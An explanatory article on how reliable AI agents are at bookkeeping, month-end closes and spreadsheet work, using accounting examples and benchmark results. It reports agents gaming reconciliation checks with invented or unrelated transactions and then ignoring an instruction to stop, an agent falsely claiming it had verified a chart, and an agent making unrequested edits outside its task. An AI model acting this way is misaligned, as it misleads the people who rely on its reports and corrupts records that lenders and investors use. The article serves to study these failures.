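# Safety of AI agents doing bookkeeping, accounting and audit work

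## What do AI agents do in accounting, and how does accounting normally catch mistakes?

Accounting means recording a business's transactions in money, summarising them, and reporting the result to people who did not see the transactions happen. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a ledger, a spreadsheet or a mailbox. Companies and accounting firms now give agents parts of this work, such as matching invoices to contracts, explaining why a balance changed, and preparing the entries needed to close the month's books. Whether this is safe depends partly on how good the agents are and partly on the checks on their work. Accountants designed most of those checks to catch human error and fraud, long before language models existed.

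### Who does the work, and who relies on it

Bookkeepers record transactions such as sales, wage payments and electricity bills as they happen. They may be employees or work for an outside firm that keeps the books of many small clients. Owners and managers are the first to rely on these records, for example to check whether there is enough money for payroll. For financial reporting, a company's accountants turn the records into financial statements under a set of accounting rules, and investors and lenders use the statements to decide what to do with their money. Tax preparers use the same records to prepare a return for the tax authority, but they follow tax law, which often counts income and costs differently.

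Internal auditors usually work for the company. They examine whether its procedures do what they should, and they report to management and the board. External auditors belong to an independent firm. They gather evidence about the financial statements, which the company prepares, and give an opinion that shareholders and lenders can rely on because they cannot inspect the books. The effect of an agent's mistake therefore depends on its role. Misreading an invoice creates an error when the agent is doing the bookkeeping, but lets someone else's error through when it is doing the audit.

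### One purchase, from invoice to financial statement

Suppose a small design studio opens on 1 March with $12,000 of its owner's money in the bank. During March it receives $8,000 from customers, pays $1,000 in rent, and orders 1,200 catalogues from a printer at $2 each. The catalogues arrive on 10 March, and the $2,400 invoice arrives on 12 March.

Before recording the invoice, the bookkeeper compares it with the purchase order and the delivery note. Accountants call this a three-way match. If the printer had delivered 1,000 catalogues and billed for 1,200, the match would expose a $400 overcharge. A manager then approves the bill.

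The bookkeeper then turns the invoice into a journal entry. Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction as equal debits and credits in at least two accounts. A debit increases an asset or a cost, and a credit increases a debt, income or the owner's stake. Here, the bookkeeper debits $2,400 to printing costs and credits the same amount to accounts payable, the account for unpaid bills. The software checks that the two sides are equal. A reviewer can do a more useful check by comparing the entry's amount, date and account with the invoice.

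The entry then goes into the general ledger, the full record of the business's accounts and the source of its financial statements. Suppliers often send statements of what their customers owe, and the bookkeeper compares these with the ledger. On 20 March, both should show that the studio owes $2,400. Late on 31 March, the studio pays by bank transfer, so the bookkeeper debits accounts payable by $2,400, which clears the debt, and credits cash.

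At the end of the month the bookkeeper lists every balance in a trial balance:

| Account | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $16,600 | |
| Rent | $1,000 | |
| Printing costs | $2,400 | |
| Owner's capital | | $12,000 |
| Sales | | $8,000 |
| **Total** | **$20,000** | **$20,000** |

The check here is that the two totals agree. It compares the ledger only with itself.

Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same thing and explaining every difference. The bank statement for 31 March shows $19,000, and the ledger shows $16,600 of cash. The $2,400 difference is the transfer, which the bank processed on 1 April, and the bookkeeper confirms this on the April statement. Unlike the trial balance, this check uses a record that the studio did not make.

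The balances then go into the financial statements. The income statement reports sales of $8,000, costs of $3,400 and a profit of $4,600. The balance sheet reports cash of $16,600, which equals the owner's $12,000 plus the profit. Someone who knows the business then compares the figures with the budget and the previous month, and asks why printing costs rose from nothing to $2,400. An order, a delivery note and an invoice account for the increase. The month-end close is the work of completing, correcting and checking a month's books before reporting them.

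### Accruals, misstatement and materiality

Suppose instead that the printer's invoice doesn't arrive until 9 April. At the end of March the ledger and the bank statement both show $19,000, and the trial balance agrees. But the studio reports a March profit of $7,000 when it earned $4,600, and a March cost will be recorded in April.

The remedy is an accrual, an entry that records income or cost in the period it belongs to, regardless of when the cash moves. On 31 March the bookkeeper debits printing costs by $2,400 and credits a liability for bills not yet received. When the invoice arrives, the bookkeeper must record it against that liability, or the cost will be counted twice. Accruals are harder than they look because somebody has to know that the catalogues came, which nothing in the ledger shows, and has to estimate the amount if the price isn't final.

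Without the accrual, the March accounts contain a misstatement, which is a difference between what the accounts report and what the accounting rules require. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) presents a system of many cooperating agents and applies it to financial reconciliation. It describes how wrong amounts end up in management reports and regulatory filings, and how wrong dates put items in the wrong period.

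Materiality is the size above which a misstatement could change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. For the studio, $2,400 is more than half of the true profit for March, which would matter to a bank considering a loan. The same error would not affect decisions about a company that earns $10 million a year. Auditors often start from a rule of thumb such as 5% of pre-tax profit, or $500,000 for that company, and adjust it using their judgement. A much smaller error can still be material, for example if it turns a loss into a profit. Errors that are immaterial individually can also add up. An agent that overstates costs by $300 on each of 2,000 invoices produces a total misstatement of $600,000.

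### Internal control and the limits of an audit

An internal control is a business procedure meant to prevent or detect errors and fraud. Businesses perform the three-way match before money leaves and the bank reconciliation afterwards. Both rely on segregation of duties, which means dividing approval, recording, custody of assets and checking so that no one party can both cause and hide an error.

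External auditors come later, typically once a year, after managers have been acting on the monthly figures for some time. They offer reasonable assurance, which is a high but not absolute level of confidence that the statements are free of material misstatement. They cannot offer absolute assurance, partly because they test only some items and draw conclusions about the rest. Many figures are also estimates about the future, such as how many customers will never pay, and no document can settle those. Forged papers or collusion between employees can defeat a competent test. Auditors must also deliver their opinion while it is still useful and at a price the client will pay. A clean audit opinion is therefore compatible with many small errors and occasionally a large one, and auditors do not promise to catch the mistakes a company's agents make.

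### What an agent adds to accounting software

Software has done much of the clerical work for decades, mostly by following fixed rules. A rules engine applies the same checks every time, such as holding any invoice that exceeds its purchase order by more than 2%. An accountant can read such a rule and know how it will treat the next invoice. But the software can't apply the rule if a printing company leaves off the order number and writes "spring run, as we discussed" instead.

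An agent can often handle that, because it can look for what was discussed. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026) describes the default design, known as ReAct, in which the model receives a task, calls a tool, reads the result and picks the next call, repeating until the task is complete. An agent asked to explain the studio's $2,400 cash difference might open the bank file, search the ledger for the amount, find the transfer, look for it in the April statement and write a note. Nobody scripted those steps, and the same agent might take different ones on another day.

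An agent might also post an entry, if it has permission to write to the ledger. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots by their ability to call tools that can change the state of the world, and says these actions sometimes go beyond what anyone intended. A chatbot's bad advice about an accrual does no harm until a person follows it, but an agent with write access can put the bad accrual straight into the books, and it will then appear in the next report.

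The two kinds of software work together more than they compete. Dhanyamraju and colleagues at SAP, a business-software company, argue that companies need fixed checks around their agents to validate outputs and enforce business rules. They tested two designs in a simulation with mock agents, which they say does not establish readiness for live use. Both designs did well when the system had fewer than ten specialist agents to choose from and worse when it had 200. The system in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* divides the work further. Its agents see only the structure of the tables and some summaries, never the financial data itself. They write code, and ordinary software runs it on the real figures. This should stop a model from inventing a number, but its code could still add up the wrong column.

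### How far agents are in use in late 2026

The broadest recent account of AI agents in accounting is *The agentic shift: Why human judgement leads AI autonomy in finance and accountancy* (Brisbourne, 2026), published in December 2026 by the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), an international professional body. It draws on interviews and roundtables with finance leaders, auditors, fraud examiners, software vendors and others in the UK, continental Europe, the US and China, so it is good evidence of what informed people see around them, but not of how many firms use agents. *Reliability and control risks hold back AI agents in finance, ACCA finds* (Umesh, 2026) reports that agents increasingly carry out tasks directly inside financial systems, but that worries about reliability and governance restrict their spread. The early uses are modest: investigating fluctuations,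 evaluating anomalies, retrieving precedents, and running the agent features that vendors build into accounting platforms. *Governance gaps constrain finance AI adoption* (Business Quarter, 2026) adds that narrow investigative tasks look promising because a professional can examine the result before relying on it.

ACCA cites APEX-Accounting, a test built on realistic month-end tasks. The best model passed fewer than a quarter of its attempts, even though it met many of the individual criteria. Accounts can tolerate small errors, which is why materiality exists, so ACCA's comment that "mostly correct" is still wrong in accounting is too strong if taken literally. But a high share of correct steps doesn't show that the errors are small. An agent can get forty-nine of fifty entries right and still leave the accounts materially wrong if the fiftieth records the catalogues at $240,000.

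ACCA also traces breakdowns to something other than bad arithmetic. As Umesh relates, trouble typically starts when an agent has no digital identity of its own or when its authority is vague, and it can then follow its instructions exactly and still cause a severe breach of control. ACCA does not want a new supervisory framework for this. It wants firms to apply the controls they already have, and to give each agent clear limits and a named human owner. "An agent can act, but it cannot answer for what it does," as Brisbourne puts it. 信報財經新聞's *ACCA:會計專業判斷是確保AI安全應用關鍵*, a Chinese-language news report from Hong Kong, lists all six recommendations:

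- set controls for agents;
- widen their autonomy in stages;
- put data, business context, processes and governance in order first;
- build bounded environments for experiments;
- count the cost of review when working out the benefit;
- keep people in the lead and train a new generation of reviewers.

The fifth deserves more attention than it usually gets, because an agent that saves a bookkeeper four hours but adds three hours of work for a reviewer saves only one hour overall.

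OpenAI's own finance department is the best-documented case of agents being used in a financial close. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI to Test Agentic AI Finance Tools In-House With PwC’s Help* (2026) reports that in May 2026, OpenAI and the accounting firm PwC announced that they would build agents and test them on OpenAI's finance staff, and that the agents would "eventually" close the books. OpenAI said its finance team was already using agents in areas such as treasury, tax, reporting and contract review. By August, the team was also using them for at least part of the close. In a webinar covered by Fortune (2026), team members described using ChatGPT Work, an OpenAI product, to automate the monthly close by pulling data from several systems into one validated dashboard. One of them also demonstrated how the product checks quarter-end materials for discrepancies between board presentations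 and actual results. OpenAI now lists the monthly close among the areas covered by 16 workflows that its finance staff built and use.

The larger aim is a "zero-day close", which, according to CFO Dive, means completing and recording transactions as they occur, so that little or no work remains when the period ends. In *What building an AI-native finance function taught me*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), writes that the company is "still building toward" this. In her model, the AI drafts an explanation of each variance and flags exceptions, while finance staff validate the numbers and sign them off. All of this comes from a company describing its own product. One of the webinar's presenters said that tasks go two to three times faster, but Friar gives no error rate. She recommends that finance chiefs track the share of transactions reconciled automatically and the number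 of exceptions that need review, but does not give OpenAI's figures for either.

Other live uses are narrower. *AI Tool Review* (2026), from NJCPA, the New Jersey society of certified public accountants, is a practitioners' account of taking one task in the monthly close from prototype to production with Anthropic's model Claude. The task was vendor reconciliation, which involved matching invoices against contracts, flagging variances and updating registers. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* reports production systems that process hundreds of invoices per cycle, but it too is the builders' account of their own work. In external audit, *How EY embedded AI agents into its audit operations* (2026), from the English professional body ICAEW, covers a rollout across the global audit operations of EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, with people kept in the loop. Less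 than a year earlier, ICAEW's *AI agents* (2025) had called the technology "relatively nascent".

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* reports that BNY says 20,000 of its employees are building agents, and that agents at DBS draft credit assessments for about 1,500 staff. Neither figure shows how much banks use agents for bookkeeping.

Vendors sell more autonomy than most of these users describe. According to *Digits Unveils Agentic Close for Accounting Firms* (Bramwell, 2026), the accounting platform Digits launched a product in June 2026 that continuously books, reconciles and reviews activity as it enters the ledger. The launch doesn't show how often the product's books are right. The technology company Maximor surveyed 100 finance chiefs at mid-sized companies, with annual revenue between $50 million and $500 million. Journal of Accountancy's *Agentic AI is handling more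 finance work* contrasts their answers with the textbook definition of an agent as software that needs little or no human oversight, because people are still very much part of the process in their accounting departments.

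## How can a ledger or spreadsheet look right and still be wrong?

Debits can equal credits even when the bookkeeper picked the wrong account, month or amount, or recorded a transaction that never happened. Most accounting software rejects an entry whose debits and credits differ, so an agent that posts through it will produce balanced books whether or not its entries are correct.

### A year of insurance in one month

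A company whose financial year ends on 31 December pays $12,000 on 1 December for twelve months of insurance starting that day. An agent reads the invoice, debits $12,000 to insurance expense and credits the same amount to cash.

By the end of December the company has used one month of cover, which cost $1,000. It still owns the other eleven months, which accountants record as an asset called a prepaid expense. The agent should have recorded $1,000 as a December cost and $11,000 as an asset, then moved $1,000 a month from the asset to costs through the following November.

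| | Agent's books | Correct books | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance cost for December | $12,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 too high |
| Prepaid insurance on 31 December | $0 | $11,000 | $11,000 too low |
| Cash paid out | $12,000 | $12,000 | None |

Leaving tax aside, profit and assets are each $11,000 too low. The balance sheet still balances, because the lower profit reduces the owners' stake by the same $11,000 that is missing from the assets. The bank reconciliation also works, because $12,000 did leave the account. Even a reviewer who pulls the invoice will find a genuine insurer and the right total, and the only clue to the error is the period of cover.

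Comparing December's insurance cost with November's would raise the question. Comparing it with the previous December's might not, because a company that made the same mistake a year earlier will see $12,000 both times. Its annual profit will even be right, because this year's costs wrongly include eleven months of next year's insurance but leave out the eleven months it recorded too early last December. But its balance sheet will still lack an $11,000 asset for the insurance it has paid for in advance.

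The error also disappears over time. From January to November each month's profit is $1,000 too high, and by 30 November the total difference has shrunk to zero. Anyone who checks the balances after that will find them correct, but the company may already have shown the incorrect December accounts to its bank.

### Which checks catch which errors

A check can find an error only if it uses information that the error didn't affect. The trial balance uses only figures from the ledger, so it misses every error in the table below. The bank statement comes from outside the ledger, but it shows only when money moved and how much.

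| Error | Example | Checks that miss it | Checks that can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong account | A $2,400 printing bill goes to rent | Trial balance, bank reconciliation, supplier's statement | Comparing the entry with the invoice, or each account with its budget |
| Wrong period | A year of insurance goes into December | Trial balance, bank reconciliation, checking the invoice total | Reading the dates of cover, or comparing costs month by month |
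| Wrong basis | A landlord splits heating costs by headcount when the lease requires floor area | Trial balance, bank reconciliation, redoing the arithmetic | Recalculating from the contract |
| Omission | Catalogues arrive in March, the invoice arrives in April, and March shows no cost | Trial balance, bank reconciliation, reviewing the entries in the ledger | Starting from delivery notes or later invoices and looking for the entry |
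| Duplicate | An invoice goes in twice and the company pays it once | Trial balance, bank reconciliation | Supplier's statement, or a search for repeated invoice numbers |
| Unsupported balancing entry | The bookkeeper posts $180 to "sundry costs" so that cash agrees with the bank | Trial balance, and the bank reconciliation itself | Asking for the document behind each entry |

If a transaction is missing, the ledger has no entry to examine, so a reviewer has to start from a delivery note or a contract. A duplicate entry is harder to spot if the company also pays twice, because the bank statement will then show both payments.

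Of these errors, only the balancing entry makes a check pass. If an agent is told to make the ledger agree with the bank, the quickest way is to post the difference to a miscellaneous account. The reconciliation then shows no difference, and the reason for the $180 discrepancy is lost.

### Two zero balances

Reconciliation can also fail when the same mistake affects both records. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), the month-end test that ACCA cites, gives a worked example of an invented law firm closing its December books. When a law firm pays an outsider for work on a client's case and expects to recover the money, the payment is an advance to the client. It belongs on the balance sheet as an asset until the firm gets it back. The firm tracked these advances in a separate ledger and in account 1300 of its general ledger.

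An agent running Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, had to reconcile account 1300 with the advance ledger and verify that the firm had classified its costs correctly. Over 19 turns and 41 tool calls, it found that both had a balance of zero, reported that they reconciled, and confirmed three supporting totals. It also found that three transactions worth $2,950 had the wrong label in a workpaper, but concluded that no dollar amounts in the general ledger needed adjusting.

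The firm had recorded $23,500 of contract attorneys' fees as an expense in account 5000, when they belonged in account 1300. As with the insurance premium, this error made both profit and assets too low. The agent had already retrieved the bills and the ledger lines, but it had not opened the addendum on cost recovery, which contained the authorisation that settled how to treat the fees. It then took the zero balance in account 1300 as evidence that there was nothing to move, although wrongly expensing advances would also leave that account at zero.

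Partway through, the agent asked whether the firm had expensed costs that it should have capitalised (recorded as an asset). But it asked this about two other cases, and left both open for later review in its final answer. A manager reading that answer would see reconciled balances, three confirmed totals, a small correction and a sensible caveat. The agent met 11 of the 24 grading criteria.

This is one run of one model, but Benchek and colleagues repeatedly found a similar pattern when they examined weak runs by the three best models. The agents found the right documents, often calculated the right intermediate figures, and then applied the wrong basis. Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released a restricted balance of $15,000. GPT-5.6 Sol should have divided by a fixed number of hotel room-nights, but it first subtracted the rooms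 that were out of order. Muse Spark 1.1 calculated an allocation correctly and then rescaled the weights. The trial balance would still balance after any of these mistakes, and redoing the arithmetic would not reveal the first two.

### What the cells of a spreadsheet hide

Accountants do much of the work around a ledger in spreadsheets, such as the schedule that spreads an insurance premium over twelve months. A spreadsheet has no double entry, so nothing forces even its totals to agree unless somebody builds in a check. The reader also can't tell from the number displayed in a cell whether a formula calculated it or somebody typed it.

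Suppose an agent building an insurance schedule enters the $12,000 annual premium in the top cell, then types 1,000 into each of the twelve months instead of a formula that divides the premium by twelve. Every figure is correct at first. The next year the premium rises to $13,200 and a bookkeeper updates the top cell, but the schedule still shows $1,000 a month instead of $1,100.

In *MBABench*, Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build whole financial workbooks and found that ChatGPT Pro and the Excel versions of Claude and ChatGPT tended to type in values instead of formulas. The values were usually right, which suggests that the agents had calculated them elsewhere and pasted them in. In a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows, the web version of Claude filled the output columns this way and left no formulas for a reviewer to trace.

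A wrong range can be just as hard to notice. In another of their cases, Claude had to add up a company's earnings over the latest four quarters, as of each quarter, but it chose a window that was off by one quarter. The quarterly figures were close together, so the answer came out right anyway, and checking only the answer would not have caught the error. The same formula would fail in a year when earnings moved sharply.

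*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tests whether agents can repair such errors. Finance professionals planted errors in 100 workbooks, averaging 21 sheets each, and did not tell the agents where they were. The table lists seven of the ten error types, with invented examples. The last column shows the share of cells needing correction that were right after Claude Opus 4.6, the best model overall, finished.

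| Error | Example | What the reader sees | Put right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed-in number | A formula contains 20% when the tax rate has its own cell | A plausible figure that ignores a change of rate | 39.5% |
| Average over the wrong range | A full-year average leaves out December | A plausible figure | 27.3% |
| Reference that shifts on copying | Each row looks for the exchange rate one cell further down | A correct first row and wrong rows below it | 56.5% |
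| Double counting | One loan appears in both short-term and long-term debt | A total that is too high | 40.3% |
| Mixed units | A figure in thousands joins a sum in dollars | A total with one part almost missing | 45.0% |
| Wrong sign | A refund increases costs | A total too high by twice the refund | 86.6% |
| Broken reference | A formula points to a deleted cell | An error message such as #REF! | 18.4% |

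Broken references are the only errors here that a reader can spot without checking anything, yet the model was worst at repairing them. One broken cell can spread error messages across many sheets, and somebody still has to trace them to the source. The high score for signs doesn't carry over to other models, as GPT-5.2 scored 20.3%.

Claude Opus 4.6 came close to correcting a 13-sheet model of the car-repair chain Monro but still left errors in it. It found all three cases of double counting and repaired two. It judged the third uncertain and left it alone, although two balance sheet lines drew on the same cells. In the end, about 90% of the cells that needed changing were right. In a banking model, it wrote textbook formulas, such as equity divided by the number of shares, but they referred to the wrong rows. It got 3 of 73 cells right and broke formulas that had worked.

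Some errors are less clear-cut. In a model of Procter & Gamble, the same agent calculated a debt-to-equity ratio of 0.4591 when the reference answer was 0.2265, because it had copied the next row's formula, which included short-term borrowing. *SpreadsheetBench 2* counts this as an error because the ratio conventionally uses only long-term debt, but many analysts include short-term debt too. The agent's real fault was not checking which definition the workbook used.

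### Why neat formatting makes this worse

An AI agent can format a workbook well and still get the data wrong. Tidy formatting is at least weak evidence of care when a person builds the workbook, because someone who lined up the columns has probably looked at the numbers too, but that link is less reliable with agents. On the chart-building tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2*, all eight models scored higher for format than for data. Claude Opus 4.6 got 82.0 for format and 72.7 for data, while the weakest model, MiniMax M2.5, got 64.7 and 31.4. The stronger models did better mainly because they handled the data better, so a reader can learn relatively little from a chart's appearance about whether a strong or weak model made it.

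Readers seem to respond to a workbook's appearance. *SpreadsheetArena* (2026) collected 4,357 votes from people who compared pairs of AI-built workbooks without knowing which model had made them. Adjusting for observable features of the workbooks narrowed the gaps between models in the ranking, which suggests that voters were partly rewarding surface features.

Formatting can also carry information that reviewers rely on. Financial modellers often use blue text for typed-in numbers, black for formulas and green for links to other sheets, so that a reviewer knows which cells to question. If an agent pastes in a result and colours it black, the reviewer may not know to question it. In one case from *SpreadsheetBench 2*, an agent was asked only to correct the colours in a financial model of the software company Atlassian. It left the colours it should have fixed and made 13 changes, mostly to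 formulas outside the task. It also changed one value from −0.3 to 0.3. If a cell like that held a growth rate, the change would turn a 30% fall into a 30% rise.

An agent's statement that it has checked its work does not replace an actual check. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 built a chart and tried three times to verify it. None of the attempts confirmed the chart, and one search of the file returned no matches. The agent then stated that the file confirmed all four data series were present. The finished chart met 3 of 23 criteria.

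### How often people get spreadsheets wrong

Spreadsheets were unreliable long before agents built them. Poon, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Spreadsheet quality assurance*, a literature review, point out that non-technical users as well as professional developers build them to support decisions. A widely quoted figure is that 94% of spreadsheets contain at least one error. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) traces this figure to Raymond Panko's 2005 review of 13 studies, which covered 88 spreadsheets in real use. For 43 of those spreadsheets, Panko could also calculate the share of cells that were wrong, which averaged 5.2%.

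Those numbers are less reliable than they look. Pryor (2008), in *Correctness is not enough*, reports field audits that found errors in 0.38% to 2.5% of cells, and laboratory studies that found 1.1% to 21%. The rates vary partly because researchers may divide by all cells, by cells with formulas, or by unique formulas, where a formula copied down a column counts once. The samples may also be biased, since auditors tend to choose workbooks that somebody already suspects or that are important enough to have had extra scrutiny.

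Small rates still add up. If a share *p* of unique formulas is wrong, and the errors are independent, Pryor gives the chance that a spreadsheet with *n* unique formulas has at least one error as

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Most large spreadsheets have been found to contain an error, which can happen even when people get nearly every formula right. In a spreadsheet with 100 unique formulas, an error rate of 0.38% per formula gives a 32% chance of at least one error. A rate of 1% gives 63%, and a rate of 2.5% gives 92%. *What We Know; What We Think* (2008) summarises laboratory experiments in which about a thousand people built spreadsheets from word problems with known answers. Errors appeared in 51% of the spreadsheets, though most had only 25 to 50 cells.

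These rates don't show whether the errors matter. The 94% includes spreadsheets with one mistake in a minor schedule as well as those with a material misstatement. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* also describes an audit of 50 working spreadsheets, which found that each instance of an error involved about ten cells on average.

### Finch: agents on real company files

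Most tests of spreadsheet agents use clean files. *FINCH* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also called FinWorkBench, uses the files that companies actually keep. Its main source is Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud and whose emails and spreadsheets later became public. It also includes spreadsheets and documents from financial institutions, governments and the World Bank.

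The test's workflows came from three sources. A language model searched Enron's emails for messages that stated a business goal and had a spreadsheet attached. It also compared successive versions of the same workbook to infer what the employee had been trying to do. For other tasks, experts started from a finished report or model and worked backwards to an instruction and a set of input files. Experts spent more than 700 hours checking and rewriting the language model's drafts, and about 40% of the workflows went through at least one revision. The test has 172 workflows, made up of 384 smaller tasks, with 1,710 spreadsheets and 27 million cells.

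Human graders compared the agent's output with the input and the reference answer. They accepted alternative solutions that worked, but failed any workflow that contained a critical error, an omission or an unintended change. GPT 5.1 Pro passed 66 of the 172 workflows (38.4%), spending an average of 16.8 minutes on each, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 25.0%. GPT 5.1 Pro's pass rate fell from 48.6% on workflows with one task to 42.4% on those with two and 33.3% on those with three, and it passed one of the 18 workflows with four or more.

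Dong and colleagues also recorded the first clear error in each failed workflow. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 35% of failures began with faulty reasoning about formulas, 25% with data from the wrong row, column or sheet, and 25% with faulty code. Misunderstood tasks accounted for 10% and bad formatting or charts for 5%. Because the researchers recorded only the first error, these shares don't show how many mistakes each workbook contained.

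In one case, a column header in a spreadsheet about natural gas contracts suggests a daily or monthly measure of how much money is at stake. The formula underneath multiplies volume and price by the number of days in the month, then adds 25 days of the following month. The total covers about 55 days because the company could wait that long for payment. An agent that reads the header and the values but not the formula will misunderstand the column and carry the error into everything it calculates from that column. In another workflow, the agent must check a headcount summary against the staff lists of 39 departments, whose layouts vary slightly. A script that works for most of the lists can miscount the rest without warning.

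Human graders who looked at the spreadsheets on screen missed that agents had replaced formulas with fixed values. An automated grader that compared the contents of the cells found these errors. It also scored Claude Opus 4.5's work at 74.4% for readability and 45.3% for correctness.

The 38.4% is for a model from late 2025, and laboratories have released much stronger ones since. A revised version of the paper adds a March 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked on 20 of the workflows. The study counts tool calls and gives no new pass rate, but it reports that when the agent's output was wrong, the agent had usually taken every necessary step and made a mistake within one, such as writing an incorrect formula in a script. Only two of the 20 runs lacked a necessary step. A manager who checked a log to see that the agent had opened the files, done the calculation and verified the output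 would therefore have approved most of the failures.

### SpreadsheetBench: the small tasks and the large ones

Two tests of very different difficulty share the name SpreadsheetBench, so their scores are easy to confuse. One, from *SpreadsheetBench* by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, uses 912 questions from online Excel forums. A typical question asks for a formula that extracts part of a text string from a column. In October 2025, Shortcut (2025), a company that sells a spreadsheet agent, listed scores on this test from 35.3% for ChatGPT Agent to 59.25% for its own product. Google later reported 70.48% for Gemini in Google Sheets on the full set, and called this near the level of human experts. By July 2026, Sigurðarson (2026), in *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without*, had reported 91.25% for an agent from the company GRID. That result is on a verified subset of 400 questions,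 so better agents don't account for all of the rise from 70%.

GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* reports 11 real failures by the company's agent, after setting aside faults in the test. Most were slips such as a missing dollar sign, the mark that stops a reference from shifting when someone copies a formula. When the company ran those 11 questions ten times each, the agent got seven of them right at least half the time. This is reassuring about the agent's ability, but less so for a firm that runs it once a month, because one correct run doesn't show that the next will avoid the same slip. The slip also won't be in the same place each time.

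*SpreadsheetBench 2*, published in June 2026, replaces the forum questions with 321 business tasks. The workbooks average 11.8 sheets, and each task requires changing an average of 593.5 cells. Except on chart tasks, an agent passes only if every cell in the finished workbook matches the reference. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score, 34.89%. It fully completed 34 of 100 financial models and fully repaired 12 of the 100 workbooks with planted errors. Scores above 90% for spreadsheet agents come from the forum questions.

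In the financial models, Claude Opus 4.6 got an average of 89.69% of the cells it had to change right per workbook, and about a third of the workbooks were perfect. Most of the output would therefore look largely correct to someone who sampled a few cells. The pass mark is strict, since an immaterial difference counts as a failure and an equivalent solution can too if the grader doesn't recognise it.

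The remaining 10% or so is higher than the error rates in most field audits of human spreadsheets, though the comparison is loose. The audits covered finished workbooks that their owners had had time to correct. The test counts only the cells that the agent had to change, and one bad formula can make hundreds of them wrong. The finance professionals who wrote the 321 tasks also made mistakes, and had to fix defects or unclear instructions in 96 of the tasks before their colleagues accepted them. *SpreadsheetBench 2* doesn't report how often people complete the same tasks perfectly, so it can't show that agents are worse than accountants.

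The best evidence on newer models is Yen and colleagues' August 2026 update, which includes Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They took their tasks from modelling competitions and a training course, and gave each workbook a single score out of 100 for accuracy, formulas and format. On easy tasks, which need little financial expertise, the best agent scored 92.4. On tasks that a recent graduate could not do without help from an experienced modeller, the best score was 72.6. The agents generally spent longer on the harder tasks, but this didn't close the gap.

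## How reliably can agents keep the books and close a month?

In a spreadsheet test, the agent gets a new file each time. In bookkeeping, the balances at the end of March are the opening balances for April, so an error that nobody finds in March carries over into the agent's work in April.

### A year of closes for one company

In July 2025, Penrose Labs, a group of AI researchers in New York, published AccountingBench, which tested what happens when errors carry over from one month to the next. Penrose gave language models a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. The models had to close the books for each month in turn, and Penrose compared their balances with those of a certified public accountant.

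Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes Penrose's finding that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month. Later the gap exceeded 15%, or about half a million dollars. At that ratio, a 1% gap would be roughly $33,000, which might already matter to a company of that size. Lee's *AI In Accounting*, a summary from an accounting firm, reports that other models could not finish even one month. It also reports that the models tended to revert to recording income and costs when cash moved, which skips the accruals.

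Members of the benchmark team explained the decline in a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces. The models could query the company's data, write their own code and consult eight months of earlier transactions. They began each month with a fresh context, so running out of context doesn't fully explain the decline. The team attributed the good first month to clean opening balances and past entries that the models could copy. In later months, the recorded balance of a bank account might start more than $100,000 off the bank statement. The models retrieved both figures but couldn't make sense of them, and either did nothing or recorded a first pass without removing duplicates, which made the following month harder still.

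Penrose also checked whether the ledger reconciled with outside records, and the models kept passing. When the numbers didn't match, some models invented transactions or used unrelated ones to make up the difference. One agent wrote in its log, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference." This is another form of the unsupported balancing entry, with a false or unrelated transaction added to support it. The team told the models not to game the check, which helped for a while, but then the models ignored the instruction.

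The test covered only one company, and the published chart shows the best of three runs for each model, so a typical run was probably worse. The models date from mid-2025, and today's would surely score higher. But none of the newer tests below follows the same books from one month to the next, so there is no good evidence on whether newer models still drift this way.

### What APEX-Accounting asks for

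APEX-Accounting, the source of the law firm's misplaced $23,500 in the previous section, tests agents on the books of ten invented companies at a single month-end. Mercor, which sells training data for AI models, built it with Ramp, which sells AI software to accountants. Forty-two experts with a median of 11 years' experience wrote the 160 tasks. These consist of 61 reconciliations, 45 schedules and accruals, 28 explanations of variances, and 26 sets of transactions to post.

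The agent receives a short request like one a manager might send, which doesn't specify a method and usually doesn't name the files. It has to find and read 7.5 files on average, and the experts planted contradictions in them as traps. It can use 91 tools, including a simple accounting package. A language model then grades the final answer, but not the agent's steps, against an average of 13.7 yes-or-no criteria.

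Benchek and colleagues ran nine models eight times on every task. The table shows the top four and the last.

| Model | Average share of criteria met | Tasks fully right on an average attempt | Tasks fully right at least once in eight | Tasks fully right all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
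| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0% | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 24.4% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

*Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks. The models made a combined 72 attempts at each task, but 93 tasks (58%) never got a fully correct answer. At least one model earned some credit on more than 95% of the tasks. Schedules and accruals were the hardest category for nearly every model. Claude Fable 5 met 51.0% of the criteria in that category and 59.4% in reconciliations.

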